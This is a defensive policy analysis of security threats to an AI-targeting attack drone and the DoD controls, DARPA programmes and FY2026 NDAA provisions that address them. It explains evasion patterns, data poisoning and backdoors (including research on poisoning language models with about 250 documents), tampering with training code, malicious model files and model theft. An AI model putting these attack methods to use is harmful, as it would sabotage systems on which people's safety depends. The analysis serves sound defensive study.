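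These results suggest that a pattern painted on a tank can fool the drone, but not reliably. The drone searches from a distance, where patterns lose their detail, and it takes 30 frames a second. If the network misses the tank in nine frames and finds it in the tenth, the operator still sees the detection. The pattern becomes more effective as the drone closes in, but by then the operator has already accepted the target. At that stage, the pattern might still make the drone lose track of the tank and miss.

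The kind of mistake the pattern causes also matters. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested patterned hull patches for uncrewed attack boats against networks that monitor a port, using only digital images. The patches hid the boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but none of 420 attempts made the network report a harmless type of vessel instead. Hiding an object seems to be much easier than giving it a false label chosen by the attacker. This is a problem for a weapon with a human operator, who can reject a wrong label but never sees a target that the network has missed.

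### What DARPA set out to learn

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on these attacks. In describing the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a network read as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences protected against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance, and GARD was meant to produce defences that worked against a wider range.

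GARD's best-documented products are tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run a defence against known attacks and vary the scenario, and a software library that covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. NDTV's *Pentagon Working On Technology To Prevent AI Killing Machines From Turning Rogue* also describes APRICOT, a public dataset of physical patches, and a set of "test dummies" that represent common ideas for defences. In March 2024, DARPA handed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). These tools are useful to a programme office but fall short of a general defence. DARPA's own summary, *GARD*, describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of the target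 and are increasingly able to withstand countermeasures.

The second programme is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). In *SABER*, DARPA says that researchers have usually tested attacks under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them "in operational settings". It concludes that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The programme is meant to learn more about those risks by building a red team, a group that plays the enemy.

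DARPA planned its SABER programme to last 24 months, according to its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning, nine months of exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, nine more with drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told the magazine that people concentrate too much on the model. An enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the system's surroundings. The toolkit therefore combines physical tricks and attacks on AI with hacking and electronic warfare, as ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* (2025) describes.

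This approach fits the drone well, because an enemy who jams the operator's link and paints the tank does more damage than one who does either alone. The jamming cuts off the operator, who might have noticed something odd. DARPA's public accounts of SABER describe plans and methods but not findings, so an authorising official can't yet use them to judge how much weight to give the laboratory results.

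### Why the recommended controls do little about paint

An attacker can evade a drone's model by painting a tank so that the model misidentifies it. Encrypting the model's weights and controlling who can log in to the drone's computer do not prevent this, because the tank's image enters through the camera, which has to accept whatever light reaches it.

Three of the recommended controls look more promising, including input validation (SI-10) and output filtering (SI-15). Input validation checks that a system's inputs have the expected form. It would stop a corrupted video file but not an image of a painted tank, because that image has the expected form. Output filtering checks whether the results are plausible. It could catch a frame in which the network reports 60 tanks in one field, so it is useful against chaff (masses of false inputs, such as cheap decoys). It can't catch a hidden tank,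 because the network normally detects nothing over most of the countryside.

The Department of Defense stresses monitoring (SI-4) more than any other control. It says monitoring can reveal behaviour that departs from what the model learned in training, attempts to flood the system with chaff, and queries designed to make monitoring consume more resources. It also recommends trend analysis. For example, an analyst comparing a month of flights might notice that drones over one valley find far fewer vehicles than other reconnaissance suggests, which would be good evidence of an evasion attack, or at least a reason to investigate.

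But monitoring needs records, and a single-use drone may never return any if the enemy jams its link. An office could still collect some by storing video at the console while the link lasts, or by sending some drones to observe and return. Even then, monitoring would help the next mission more than the current one.

The office can eliminate the threat from training that continues after deployment by freezing the model's weights, but it can't fully eliminate the other threats in this group. Even with frozen weights, an enemy can provoke false alarms day after day until operators stop trusting the model.

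### Other sensors, operators and tougher training

Defenders of AI-enabled weapons can reply that nobody should rely on a neural network and one camera alone. They can argue that a second sensor, an alert operator and better training would each limit the effect of a painted pattern, but the evidence for these remedies is uneven.

Reifschneider tests a second sensor in the most detail, though in a port and not on a drone. The simplest arrangement is a presence check, which raises an alarm when radar tracks something that the camera hasn't reported. It defeats the hull patches, since a boat they hide from the camera still shows up on radar. It doesn't stop an ordinary disguise, because the camera and radar both detect a boat and no alarm sounds. Houthi forces, for example, have used fishing boats as camouflage for attacks and have put dummies aboard some craft to make them look crewed.

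Reifschneider therefore compared the type of boat the camera reports with the way the boat moves. He took recorded approaches by harmless boats and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack. When a supposed pleasure craft headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles, a check on closing speed flagged 94 to 95 per cent of the attacks, compared with 12 per cent for a plain speed limit.

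An attacker can stay below the threshold of about 11 knots, but then needs at least 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles. A better tactic is to approach at an angle and turn in at the final mile, which leaves the defender about half a minute of warning. The two checks together flagged 4.9 per cent of harmless approaches, including 12.3 per cent of those by pleasure craft. The study used transponder records instead of radar, so real equipment might do better or worse.

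A second sensor makes deception harder but not impossible, and it would help the drone less than it helps the port. A parked tank has no motion for the sensors to compare. A small radar or a heat-sensing camera might show that something large and warm is in the field, but it would add weight and cost. A port can also respond to an unexplained radar track by sending a patrol boat to look. If an attack drone's two sensors disagree, it has reason to ask a person or break off, but not to attack, because the object its camera can't identify may be a school bus.

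The second remedy relies on the operator. The Department of Defense counts human responsibility for an AI system's use among the mitigations for this stage. In a DARPA trial at Fort Knox in October 2026, for example, four ground vehicles moved and detected targets on their own, but a person had to approve every engagement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* adds that the operator received each detection as a cropped image of what the robot had seen.

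That arrangement gives good protection against false targets but, like the drone's console, none against hidden ones.

People also miss things when they have all the information. Reifschneider cites an experiment with simulated security cameras in which two-thirds of operators overlooked an important event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. Speed makes careful checking harder. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that in an exercise in Morocco, an AI-supported decision that might once have taken two or three hours took three minutes. A person still approved the target and ordered the artillery to fire, but may not have had time to question the AI's output.

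Robust training, the third remedy, has the least evidence for weapons of this kind. It adds attacked pictures to the training examples so that the network learns to cope with them. Related defences smooth the picture, search it for patches and paint over them, or prove mathematically that a patch below a certain size can't change the result. Shrestha and colleagues list several of these defences but tested none. They suspect that defences that look for sharp, busy detail may struggle with printable decals, whose patterns are smoother than those researchers usually test. They also warn that tests of a defence need the same plain-marking control as tests of an attack, or the defence will get credit for removing an effect that the pattern never had.

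### Queries, and access to the network

More than half of the Department's 23 threats become easier if the attacker can query the model, that is, feed it inputs and see its outputs. With enough input-output pairs, an attacker can train a proxy, a second network g for which g(x) is close to the model's output f(x), and then use the proxy to design attacks in private. If the model is a recognition service on a headquarters server, anyone with an account can do this. On such a server, limits on accounts and the number of queries, along with monitoring for unusual use, make the attack slower and easier to notice.

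The drone in flight has no such interface. The enemy can only observe which vehicles it attacks, and those attacks also depend on the operator's choices. But the drone sends labelled pictures to the console by radio. An enemy who could read that link would get the image-label pairs needed to train a proxy model, without having to query the drone's model. Encrypting the link therefore helps protect the model as well as hide the drone's position.

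The Department's list for systems in use includes SC-13, which covers cryptographic protection in general, but omits SC-8, which covers information in transit and which the Department recommends during development. SI-7, the check for unauthorised changes to software and information, is likewise missing. Either control may still apply to the drone through its formal ratings, but a team that used the guide's list as its only checklist would find no entry for checking the weights of a fielded drone.

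An attacker with access to the drone's network can use more ordinary attacks, such as the malformed message that restarts the onboard computer. The recommended controls handle these threats best. If the drone identifies every device that contacts it, refuses connections it doesn't need and runs only approved software, an intruder has few ways in. Neither the attacks nor the controls are specific to AI, and security staff have decades of practice with both.

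### What a recovered drone gives away

A drone that comes down intact gives the enemy the combined advantages of the other three positions. If they can get it running, they can query its model without limits or monitoring, and they don't need to query it if they can read the weights.

In Reifschneider's tests, a patch designed with full access to the detector hid the boat in 18 per cent of pictures for one network and 23 per cent for another. A patch designed on a different type of network hid it in 5 to 8 per cent. Knowledge of the model seems to have made the attack roughly three times as effective, though each percentage is based on fewer than 40 pictures.

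In the middle case, where the attacker knew only the network's family and practised on a member of a different size, the patch succeeded 18 to 29 per cent of the time, no worse than with the exact weights. If that holds more widely, encrypting the weights protects the drone less than its owners might hope, because an enemy might do fairly well without ever recovering one. The contractor started from a public pre-trained model, and an enemy could learn which one from a brochure, a conference talk or a leaked parts list. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* also suggests this, since it describes camouflage designed against several models at once.

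Keeping the weights secret still helps hide what the drone looks for, which an enemy could work out from the labels the network can give (the Department calls these its ontology). A missing label may be the most valuable discovery, because the enemy would then know which launcher to send forward. A rival with the weights could also avoid the cost of collecting and labelling pictures for its own drone.

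An attacker may also be able to extract information about the training data. In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct training examples from the model. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a picture and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Networks often assign higher confidence to pictures they were trained on, which can reveal that a picture was in the training set. If a picture could only have come from a secret satellite or from an agent inside a particular depot, learning that it was in the training set could expose the source.

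Kressel and colleagues conclude that if exposure to sensitive information has changed a model, its owners must assume the model now contains that information and protect the model accordingly. They were writing mainly about language models, from which a user may be able to extract text. Recovering a whole photograph from a network that outputs only boxes and labels is probably much harder. DARPA notes that research has confirmed the theoretical risk of model stealing, but its general warning that such research took place in controlled laboratory conditions covers that work too. The rule is still sensible for the drone because it takes little effort to apply before training. The office can leave out pictures whose source it must not reveal, or accept that a drone trained on them needs the same protection as the pictures.

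### Anti-tamper policy

In its list of controls for systems in use, the Department of Defense recommends encrypting stored weights. It also recommends tainting, which means planting something in the data that later reveals a theft but doesn't prevent it. For example, the contractor could train the network to give a peculiar answer to one secret picture. If an enemy drone ever gave the same answer to that picture, the network's owners would have proof that it was stolen.

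The guide's thorough disposal rules cover a model's weights, data and test results, but they work only while the owner still has the equipment. The Department's list of controls for systems in use has none for tamper resistance. The federal catalogue has one, SR-9, in its supply chain family, but the Department left that whole family out of its list.

A programme office has to look to other documents for this protection. The Department lists two among the guide's references: Instruction 5200.39, on critical program information, and Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper*. Critical program information means the elements of a weapon that give American forces a technical advantage, which would be weakened if those elements were compromised. It can include algorithms as well as hardware. The instruction covers how to identify and protect these elements, and the directive covers the engineering that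 stops or slows an enemy who tries to extract them from a captured or exported weapon.

The office must therefore first decide whether the drone's network qualifies. A public model with a few hours of extra training on photographs from the internet probably does not, and expensive protection for it would be wasted. A network that recognises a new missile launcher from classified pictures is much more likely to qualify. One version of a network may qualify when another does not, so the office should reassess whenever the contractor trains on a new kind of data.

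If the network does qualify, the most practical measure may be to destroy the encryption key rather than the weights. The Department already treats destroying encryption keys as the way to destroy data stored in the cloud. A key is only a few dozen bytes long, so a drone could erase it instantly, even with almost no battery left, and the enemy would be unable to read the weights stored on the chip. However, a readable copy would remain in working memory until the power failed, and a hard landing could still trigger the erasure by mistake.

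Anti-tamper measures mostly delay an attacker. A well-equipped laboratory with several recovered drones may get through them in a few months. That delay is enough for a network that the contractor replaces every few weeks, though it does not protect the secrets in the old training data. A missile that carries the same network for ten years needs far stronger protection. In both cases the office has to decide early, because a processor that keeps its key out of reach must be designed into the circuit board, and a software update cannot add one to 600 finished drones.

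## Protecting the data, weights and parts a model is built from

Encryption and anti-tamper parts protect a network that is already on the drone. An enemy can also interfere months earlier, while other people are collecting pictures, training the network or making the chip that will run it. The Department of Defense's AI tailoring guide lists hardware, data, software and the model as parts of the supply chain that an enemy might compromise. It also recommends one list of security controls for designing and buying an AI system and another for developing it.

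Civilian and intelligence agencies have also issued advice. The National Security Agency (NSA) and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security* (2025) in May 2025. A wider group followed on 6 March 2026 with *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ). According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*, Japan, South Korea and Singapore also took part. None of this advice binds the drone's programme office. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" defence companies and owners of national security systems to review the 2025 guidance.

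### From photographs to a finished drone

Suppose the contractor trains the network on 200,000 labelled pictures taken by the army, sold by a data company or found on public websites. An attacker who can reach any of these sources can add pictures without changing the originals, which the Department of Defense calls data injection. The added pictures might show tanks with a white chevron on the turret but be labelled "lorry". Comparing the dataset with the delivery record will expose pictures added after delivery, but any that came with the delivery will match the record, so somebody has to look at the pictures themselves. The NSA advises checking a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material, as far as possible, before taking it in, and digitally signing it at that point.

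The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) counts low-quality and biased data as a supply chain risk even without an attack. That is sensible for the drone, because someone who checks a sample of pictures will find wrong labels whether an enemy planted them or a labeller made a mistake.

The relabelled rocket launchers are an example of data manipulation, in which an attacker changes pictures or labels already in the set. If the army labelled its own test pictures and kept them out of the intruder's reach, the network would probably fail its first test.

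The downloaded pre-trained model may already have a backdoor in its weights, and its file may run hidden code when someone opens it. Many models are distributed in a format built on pickle, a Python tool for saving data, and a pickle file can include commands that the computer runs when it loads the file. Such code could copy the pictures or change the labels on the contractor's computers. Engineers can open the file on an isolated machine first, or insist on a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and their descriptions. But a safer format does not remove a backdoor, because the weights stay the same.

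For models trained by a third party, the NSA wants the developers to give assurances about their training data and certify that it contained no known compromised material. An honest developer could still be wrong, because the data may contain compromised material that nobody has detected. Websites that offer free models may not provide any such guarantees, and in that case the NSA advises caution.

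Ordinary security tools work best on software libraries. The contractor's training code may depend on dozens of them, and a library that has been tampered with could alter each picture as it loads. Engineers can lock the code to approved versions, check each download against its published hash and scan for known vulnerabilities.

An intruder on the training computers can also change the learning process or the model itself, which the Department calls logic corruption. For example, two lines added to the training program could paint a chevron on every five-hundredth picture and change its label in memory. The stored pictures would remain unchanged, so every check on them would pass. Somebody would have to compare the program with the version that reviewers approved, or find the change in the logs. The Department tells organisations to monitor training for such changes and suggests cutting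 the training computers off from other networks.

The onboard chip is the hardest part to check because a malicious circuit may stay idle through every electrical test. Laboratories can open a chip and photograph its layers, but this destroys the sample and can't confirm that the other 599 chips are safe. Buyers therefore depend mostly on knowing who made the chips.

Each update to the network repeats most of this chain with new pictures and perhaps new suppliers, so the Department wants supply chain reviews repeated with each release of updated functions. The March 2026 guidance may help an office write its questions. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, it covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Third-party services would include a labelling company, which an office might otherwise forget.

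### How few poisoned examples an attacker needs

A backdoored network works normally until its input contains the trigger. The largest experiment on how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text.

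The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with a harmless passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred randomly chosen word fragments. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

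The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the absolute number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share, which would make larger models harder to poison.

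They then looked at fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which is closer to what the drone's contractor does. They taught an eight-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

Small numbers matter because they defeat spot checks. If an attacker has planted 250 pictures among the contractor's 200,000, one picture in 800 is bad. A reviewer who looks at 1,000 pictures at random will see none of them with probability

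(1 − 1/800)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.29

The reviewer would have to look at about 2,400 pictures for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that had been sabotaged, and would then have to recognise the change as deliberate rather than a labelling mistake.

The researchers acknowledge that their backdoors were simple and that they did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later stages that turn a raw language model into a product. In a side experiment, they used a backdoor whose trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they could not explain why.

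### From text to pictures

The figure of 250 applies to language models and should not be used in a drone's risk assessment, but the reason behind it probably applies to drones too. A trigger is rare and distinctive, so clean examples provide no information about it, and adding more of them does not contradict what the model learns from the poisoned ones. This should be true whether the trigger is a phrase or a visual mark such as a chevron.

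In 2017 research on images, which Souly and colleagues cite, Chen and colleagues similarly reported that about 50 poisoned pictures were enough to backdoor a face recogniser with a success rate above 90 per cent. Their triggers included things a person could wear, such as glasses.

The contractor's network sees each picture many times during training, whereas a language model usually reads most documents once, so one poisoned picture may have more effect. The drone's network also has to find an object and draw a box around it, which is harder to corrupt in a controlled way than naming a face. The trigger has to work despite height, blur and bad light, the same conditions that defeated printed decals in physical tests of evasion. A backdoor has an advantage over evasion in these conditions, because the attacker can choose a large, plain pattern and train the network to respond to it, instead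 of having to find a pattern that happens to fool a finished network.

Souly and colleagues found, surprisingly, that a larger training set gives no protection against poisoning. This matters more for the downloaded pre-trained model than for the contractor's own pictures. In a set of 200,000 pictures, 250 poisoned ones make up more than 0.1 per cent. The pre-trained model may have learned from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which nobody has checked one by one.

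Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in 2017 that a backdoor in a downloaded model can survive further training. Their network classified American road signs, and misclassified a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. After they retrained it for a different task, the sticker still lowered its accuracy by 25 per cent on average. They had left much of the original network unchanged, as engineers often do to save time. A contractor who retrains every layer might damage the backdoor more, but could not assume it had gone.

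### Which controls apply to the model

In its two lists, the Department of Defense marks whether each control is a priority for the model, for the infrastructure layer or for both. These are the ones that bear most directly on the supply chain:

| Control | What it asks for | Model | Infrastructure layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-6, supplier assessments and reviews | Assess the risks that suppliers bring | Yes | Yes |
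| SR-6(1), testing and analysis | Test or analyse what suppliers do and deliver | No | Yes |
| SR-4, provenance | Record origin and history | Yes | No |
| SR-4(3), validate as genuine | Check that a delivery is genuine and unaltered | Yes | No |
| SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | Run a programme against tampering | Yes | No |
| SR-8, notification agreements | Get suppliers to agree to report compromises | Yes | Yes |
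| SI-7, integrity | Detect unauthorised changes | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7(1), integrity checks | Repeat the check at set times or events | Yes | No |
| SI-7(6), cryptographic protection | Use cryptography to detect changes | No | Yes |
| SI-7(12), integrity verification | Check user-installed software before it runs | No | Yes |
| SI-7(15), code authentication | Authenticate software before installing it | Yes | No |
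| SA-11(1), static code analysis | Search code for flaws without running it | Yes | Yes |

Some of the marks are easy to explain. For example, the cryptography in SI-7(6) has to come from the computer that hosts the model. Others are odd. Provenance and tamper detection are priorities only for the model, even though the processor also has a provenance and is the part someone could physically open. Testing and analysis under SR-6(1) is a priority only for the infrastructure layer, although data companies need it at least as much as server vendors.

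Even after a "no", the drone may still need the control, because its formal ratings may call for it and the Department calls its tables a "reasonable starting point". An office could apply the supply chain controls to both.

Dividing the controls by phase creates a bigger problem. Supplier reviews, provenance and tamper detection appear in the list for design and purchase, but the only control from the supply chain family in the development list is SR-8. A team that has already bought its first pictures and is working from the development list would find no reminder to record where the next batch came from.

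Static code analysis is also less useful for a model than it sounds. It examines program code, so it could find the two lines that paint chevrons during training, but it finds nothing in the weights, which are millions of numbers and contain no instructions.

### What a signature proves

The fingerprint that the drone compares is a cryptographic hash, H(w), where w is the file of weights and H is the hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. To sign the weights, the contractor encodes H(w) with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

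Suppose an intruder mislabels the rocket launchers in a network's training data before engineers train the network and sign its weights. Another intruder later replaces the signed weights on the contractor's server. When soldiers load the file onto a drone, the signature check fails and reveals the replacement. The contractor restores the original file, which passes the check, but the network still ignores rocket launchers because it was trained on the wrong labels. The check can detect changes made to the weights after signing, but not faults they already had when the engineers signed them.

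Signing earlier closes part of this gap. If the labelling team had signed its labels on 1 March and the training program had checked the signatures, the program would have stopped on 10 March. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having people sign any changes they make. It also recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite.

If a labeller with a valid key changed the labels, every check would still pass. But once somebody noticed the fault, the ledger would show who had signed those labels and what else that person had worked on. The engineers could then remove that person's work and retrain, instead of discarding the whole dataset.

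Signatures also stop an attacker who replaces both the drone's weights and its stored fingerprint. The drone holds the public key in read-only memory. To forge a signature, the attacker would need the secret key, which the contractor can keep on a device with no network connection. An old network with a known blind spot still has a valid signature, so the drone should refuse any version older than the one it has. The NSA advises using signatures that can resist a future quantum computer, which is worth doing from the start for a missile that will serve for decades.

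### Mission-critical functions and parts

The agencies' advice on data is voluntary, but DoD organisations must follow Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024). It applies to national security systems, including the drone.

A mission-critical function is one whose compromise would make the system less able to do its core job. Engineers identify these functions through a criticality analysis, in which they list the system's missions, break each into functions, trace every function to the hardware, software and firmware that performs it, and judge the effect of a failure. For the drone, finding a target is a mission-critical function, and it depends on the camera, the network, the processor and the software libraries that connect them.

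Each of those is then a critical component, as is any part that could open a way into a critical function because of the system's design. A battery monitor might qualify if it shares a data line with the guidance computer. Spare parts also count, such as a memory card that a depot buys six years after the first delivery.

DoD requires its organisations to use intelligence about the suppliers of critical components when they decide which risks to take. The Defense Intelligence Agency analyses the threat from those suppliers and prioritises requests when they exceed its capacity, so a small drone programme might have to wait. The programme office must record its critical components and protective measures in a program protection plan.

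The rule for custom chips is stricter. A company that designs and makes a chip specifically for military use must be accredited by the Defense Microelectronics Activity, unless the head of the service or agency approves an exception. A cheap drone probably uses a commercial processor, which this rule does not cover, so the office would have to rely on tests and on what it can learn about the maker. CSIAC says it added a separate instruction on access to trusted microelectronics, 5200.50, to its policy chart in July 2025.

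DoD's definition of assurance applies well to neural networks. It is confidence that a system will function "as intended, and only as intended", and a backdoored network fails because it also does something unintended. But the instruction's examples of relevant technology are items such as circuit boards, software and networks. An office can reasonably treat the weights as software. The training pictures are harder to place because they are not a component of the drone. The best argument for covering them is that DoD wants visibility of the lower tiers of a supply chain, and the firm that labels the pictures is a supplier to the supplier. That argument is not in the instruction, so the office has to make it.

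### Bills of materials

The Department of Defense wants a model's evidence to include a software bill of materials, which lets the army check whether the drone uses a library with a known flaw. But an ordinary bill might list forty libraries and leave out the weights and the training data.

A bill of materials for AI would add the pre-trained model and its version, each dataset, the companies that labelled it, the training program and a hash of every item. Two widely used industry formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, already have fields for models and datasets. Official American practice is less advanced. Code.mil, a Pentagon software website, lists "Machine Learning Bill of Materials" in its glossary but does not require one. The AI tailoring guide does not call for one by name either, but it defines a data card, which an office could require in the contract. A data card is a document describing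 how people collected, processed, used and secured a dataset.

A bill of materials can only list what somebody knows. Kressel and colleagues observe that vendors of commercial language models do not describe their huge training sets well, and that the origin of the data behind models from adversaries such as China is unknown. The drone's bill might therefore name the pre-trained model correctly but not say what data it was trained on.

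Even so, the entry would be worth having. If the download site announced next year that an intruder had replaced that model with a bad copy for three weeks in May, the army could use the entry to find out in an afternoon whether the model in its 600 drones was built from that copy, rather than depend on an engineer's memory.

### Looking for a backdoor in finished weights

Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors because the attacker designs the network to pass them. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned models that went through fine-tuning behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well as clean models on standard tests. The poisoned models also mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. A tester who guessed that the drone's trigger was a chevron, but painted it upside down, might see nothing unusual.

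Some tools examine the network directly. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri and colleagues, 2020) describes a handful of artificial images that make clean and poisoned networks respond differently. The check takes only moments, and the paper reports good results on thousands of networks. But the method must first learn from a large collection of networks known to be clean or poisoned, and the drone's attacker may use a type of trigger that the collection never included. The networks in the study also classified small images, while the drone's network searches large frames for objects.

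Another approach, fine-pruning, is meant to remove a backdoor without finding it first. Engineers delete the parts of the network that stay inactive on clean pictures, because a backdoor may depend on them, and then train the rest a little more. This is risky in a weapon because some of the deleted parts may be needed to recognise a rare vehicle that was missing from the clean pictures.

Some backdoors may also be impossible for any tool to detect, so a clean scan cannot count as proof that a model has none. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, somebody who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs will find. For certain simple networks, even a person who reads all the weights cannot find it. The proof does not show that real attackers build such backdoors, and a careless attacker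 may well leave traces.

Kressel and colleagues reach a similar view from practice, writing that most organisations that acquire a large language model have "little or no method of determining the risks" of running it. The drone's office is better placed to assess the risks of its network, which is far smaller and whose makers control more of its training, mainly because the office can insist on good records from the start.

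The military could also buy a second network from a different contractor, trained on different images and built from a different downloaded model, and run both networks on the same recorded flights. A person can then review the frames where the two disagree. Most disagreements will be ordinary errors, but some could reveal a backdoor unless an attacker has poisoned both networks in the same way. The comparison can reveal a backdoor only if its trigger appears in the recordings, and a patient enemy will avoid showing the trigger until the attack. The Department of Defense says that trust in the supply chain is not enough and that AI also needs testing in realistic, contested conditions.

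## What the law requires of contractors and which suppliers it excludes

The drone's programme office can require good records and clean training data only if its contract gives it the right to. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress told the Department to add AI security requirements to its contract rules. Other laws let the Department exclude a supplier, and in 2026 it used two of them against Anthropic, an American AI company.

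### What Congress ordered

Section 1512 of the act applies to the Department itself. Congress gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a Department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI into effect, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The policy must address threats specific to AI, of which Congress named seven: model serialisation attacks (such as commands hidden in a pickle file), model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks.

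Prompt injection and jailbreaks are ways to make a language model ignore its instructions, so they don't apply to the drone's network, which takes no instructions in words. A serialisation attack is a more realistic danger because the contractor started from a downloaded model. The list omits evasion, such as painting a tank to fool the network, although this may well be the first attack the drone faces. Congress introduced the list with the word "including", so the policy should arguably cover evasion anyway, but the Department could easily leave it out.

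The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, draw on industry-recognised frameworks, and require staff training. The Secretary had to report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on how well the Department's current practices work and where the gaps are. Congress also asked for an assessment of unauthorised AI software, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern".

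The section that affects contractors is Section 1513, which requires the Secretary to develop a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI that the Department acquires. The Secretary must then change the Department's contract rules (the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement) or "take other similar action" to make contractors follow the framework. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers source code, weights, training methods, the data used in development and the software used to evaluate a system's trustworthiness. It clearly covers the drone's training pictures, which are hard to fit under the Department's older rules on critical components.

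Congress named insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, accidental exposure and theft among the risks. A labeller paid to mislabel rocket launchers would be both an insider threat and a case of data poisoning. Evasion is missing from this list too, unless "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems" includes painting the object the system observes, which would stretch the phrase.

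### How much protection, and at what cost

Section 1513 requires protection proportional to the harm that theft of the technology or tampering with it would cause. A neural network that is hardly worth stealing may therefore still need protection, because tampering could make a drone that uses it attack the wrong vehicle.

The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest skilled attackers most. Its strictest requirements should provide protection similar to that of a national security system. The drone's onboard computers already have that legal status, but the contractor's training computers generally do not, so Congress is extending near-military protection to company premises for the most capable models. An enemy army might want a small image recogniser more than a chatbot, but the recogniser would probably not be capable enough to qualify.

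The Secretary must also weigh the security benefit of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development and deployment, and must tailor them narrowly to what each contractor does. A company that only stores the weights should not face the same duties as one that trains them. Suppose a rule that two people must approve every label would delay the drone's next network by three weeks. The contractor could cite this part of the statute against the rule, and the Department would have to respond with an estimate of what the rule prevents. That estimate would be hard to make, because successful poisoning may never be discovered, while the delay is easy to measure.

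The definition of who must comply may leave out some subcontractors. A "covered entity" is one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology under a contract or other agreement with the Department. The drone's maker meets this definition. Its labelling company handles covered data but seems to fall outside the definition because it contracts only with the maker. The Department could cover such companies by requiring contractors to pass the duties down to their subcontractors, as it does with other security clauses.

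### What the Department has delivered

It is uncertain whether the Department met its June and August 2026 deadlines. Congress did not require it to publish the policy or the report, so both could exist unpublished. No section 1513 framework or draft contract clause had become public by late 2026 either, though these could also exist.

Two known documents partly cover this subject. The AI tailoring guide predates the act and is mostly optional, and the September 2026 software instruction deals mainly with how the Department develops and buys software. The next defence act may add more, but the two chambers disagreed over its AI provisions. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon but does not link it to that act.

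Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, a law firm's analysis, notes that Congress asked only for a status update by 16 June 2026, and that an earlier certification scheme, ordered in the act for fiscal year 2020, took years to finish. The contract clause for that scheme took effect in November 2025, almost six years after the act. At the same pace, a clause for AI would take effect near the end of 2031, when a drone bought today may be obsolete. The Department could move faster because Congress told it to build on existing schemes where feasible, but a programme office signing a contract now should write its own terms for data and model weights.

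### What the existing certification protects

Crowell & Moring compares section 1513 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Department uses to check that companies protect two kinds of government information on their own computers. Federal contract information covers most non-public information that a company receives or produces under a contract. Controlled unclassified information is sensitive but not secret, such as a drawing of the drone's circuit board.

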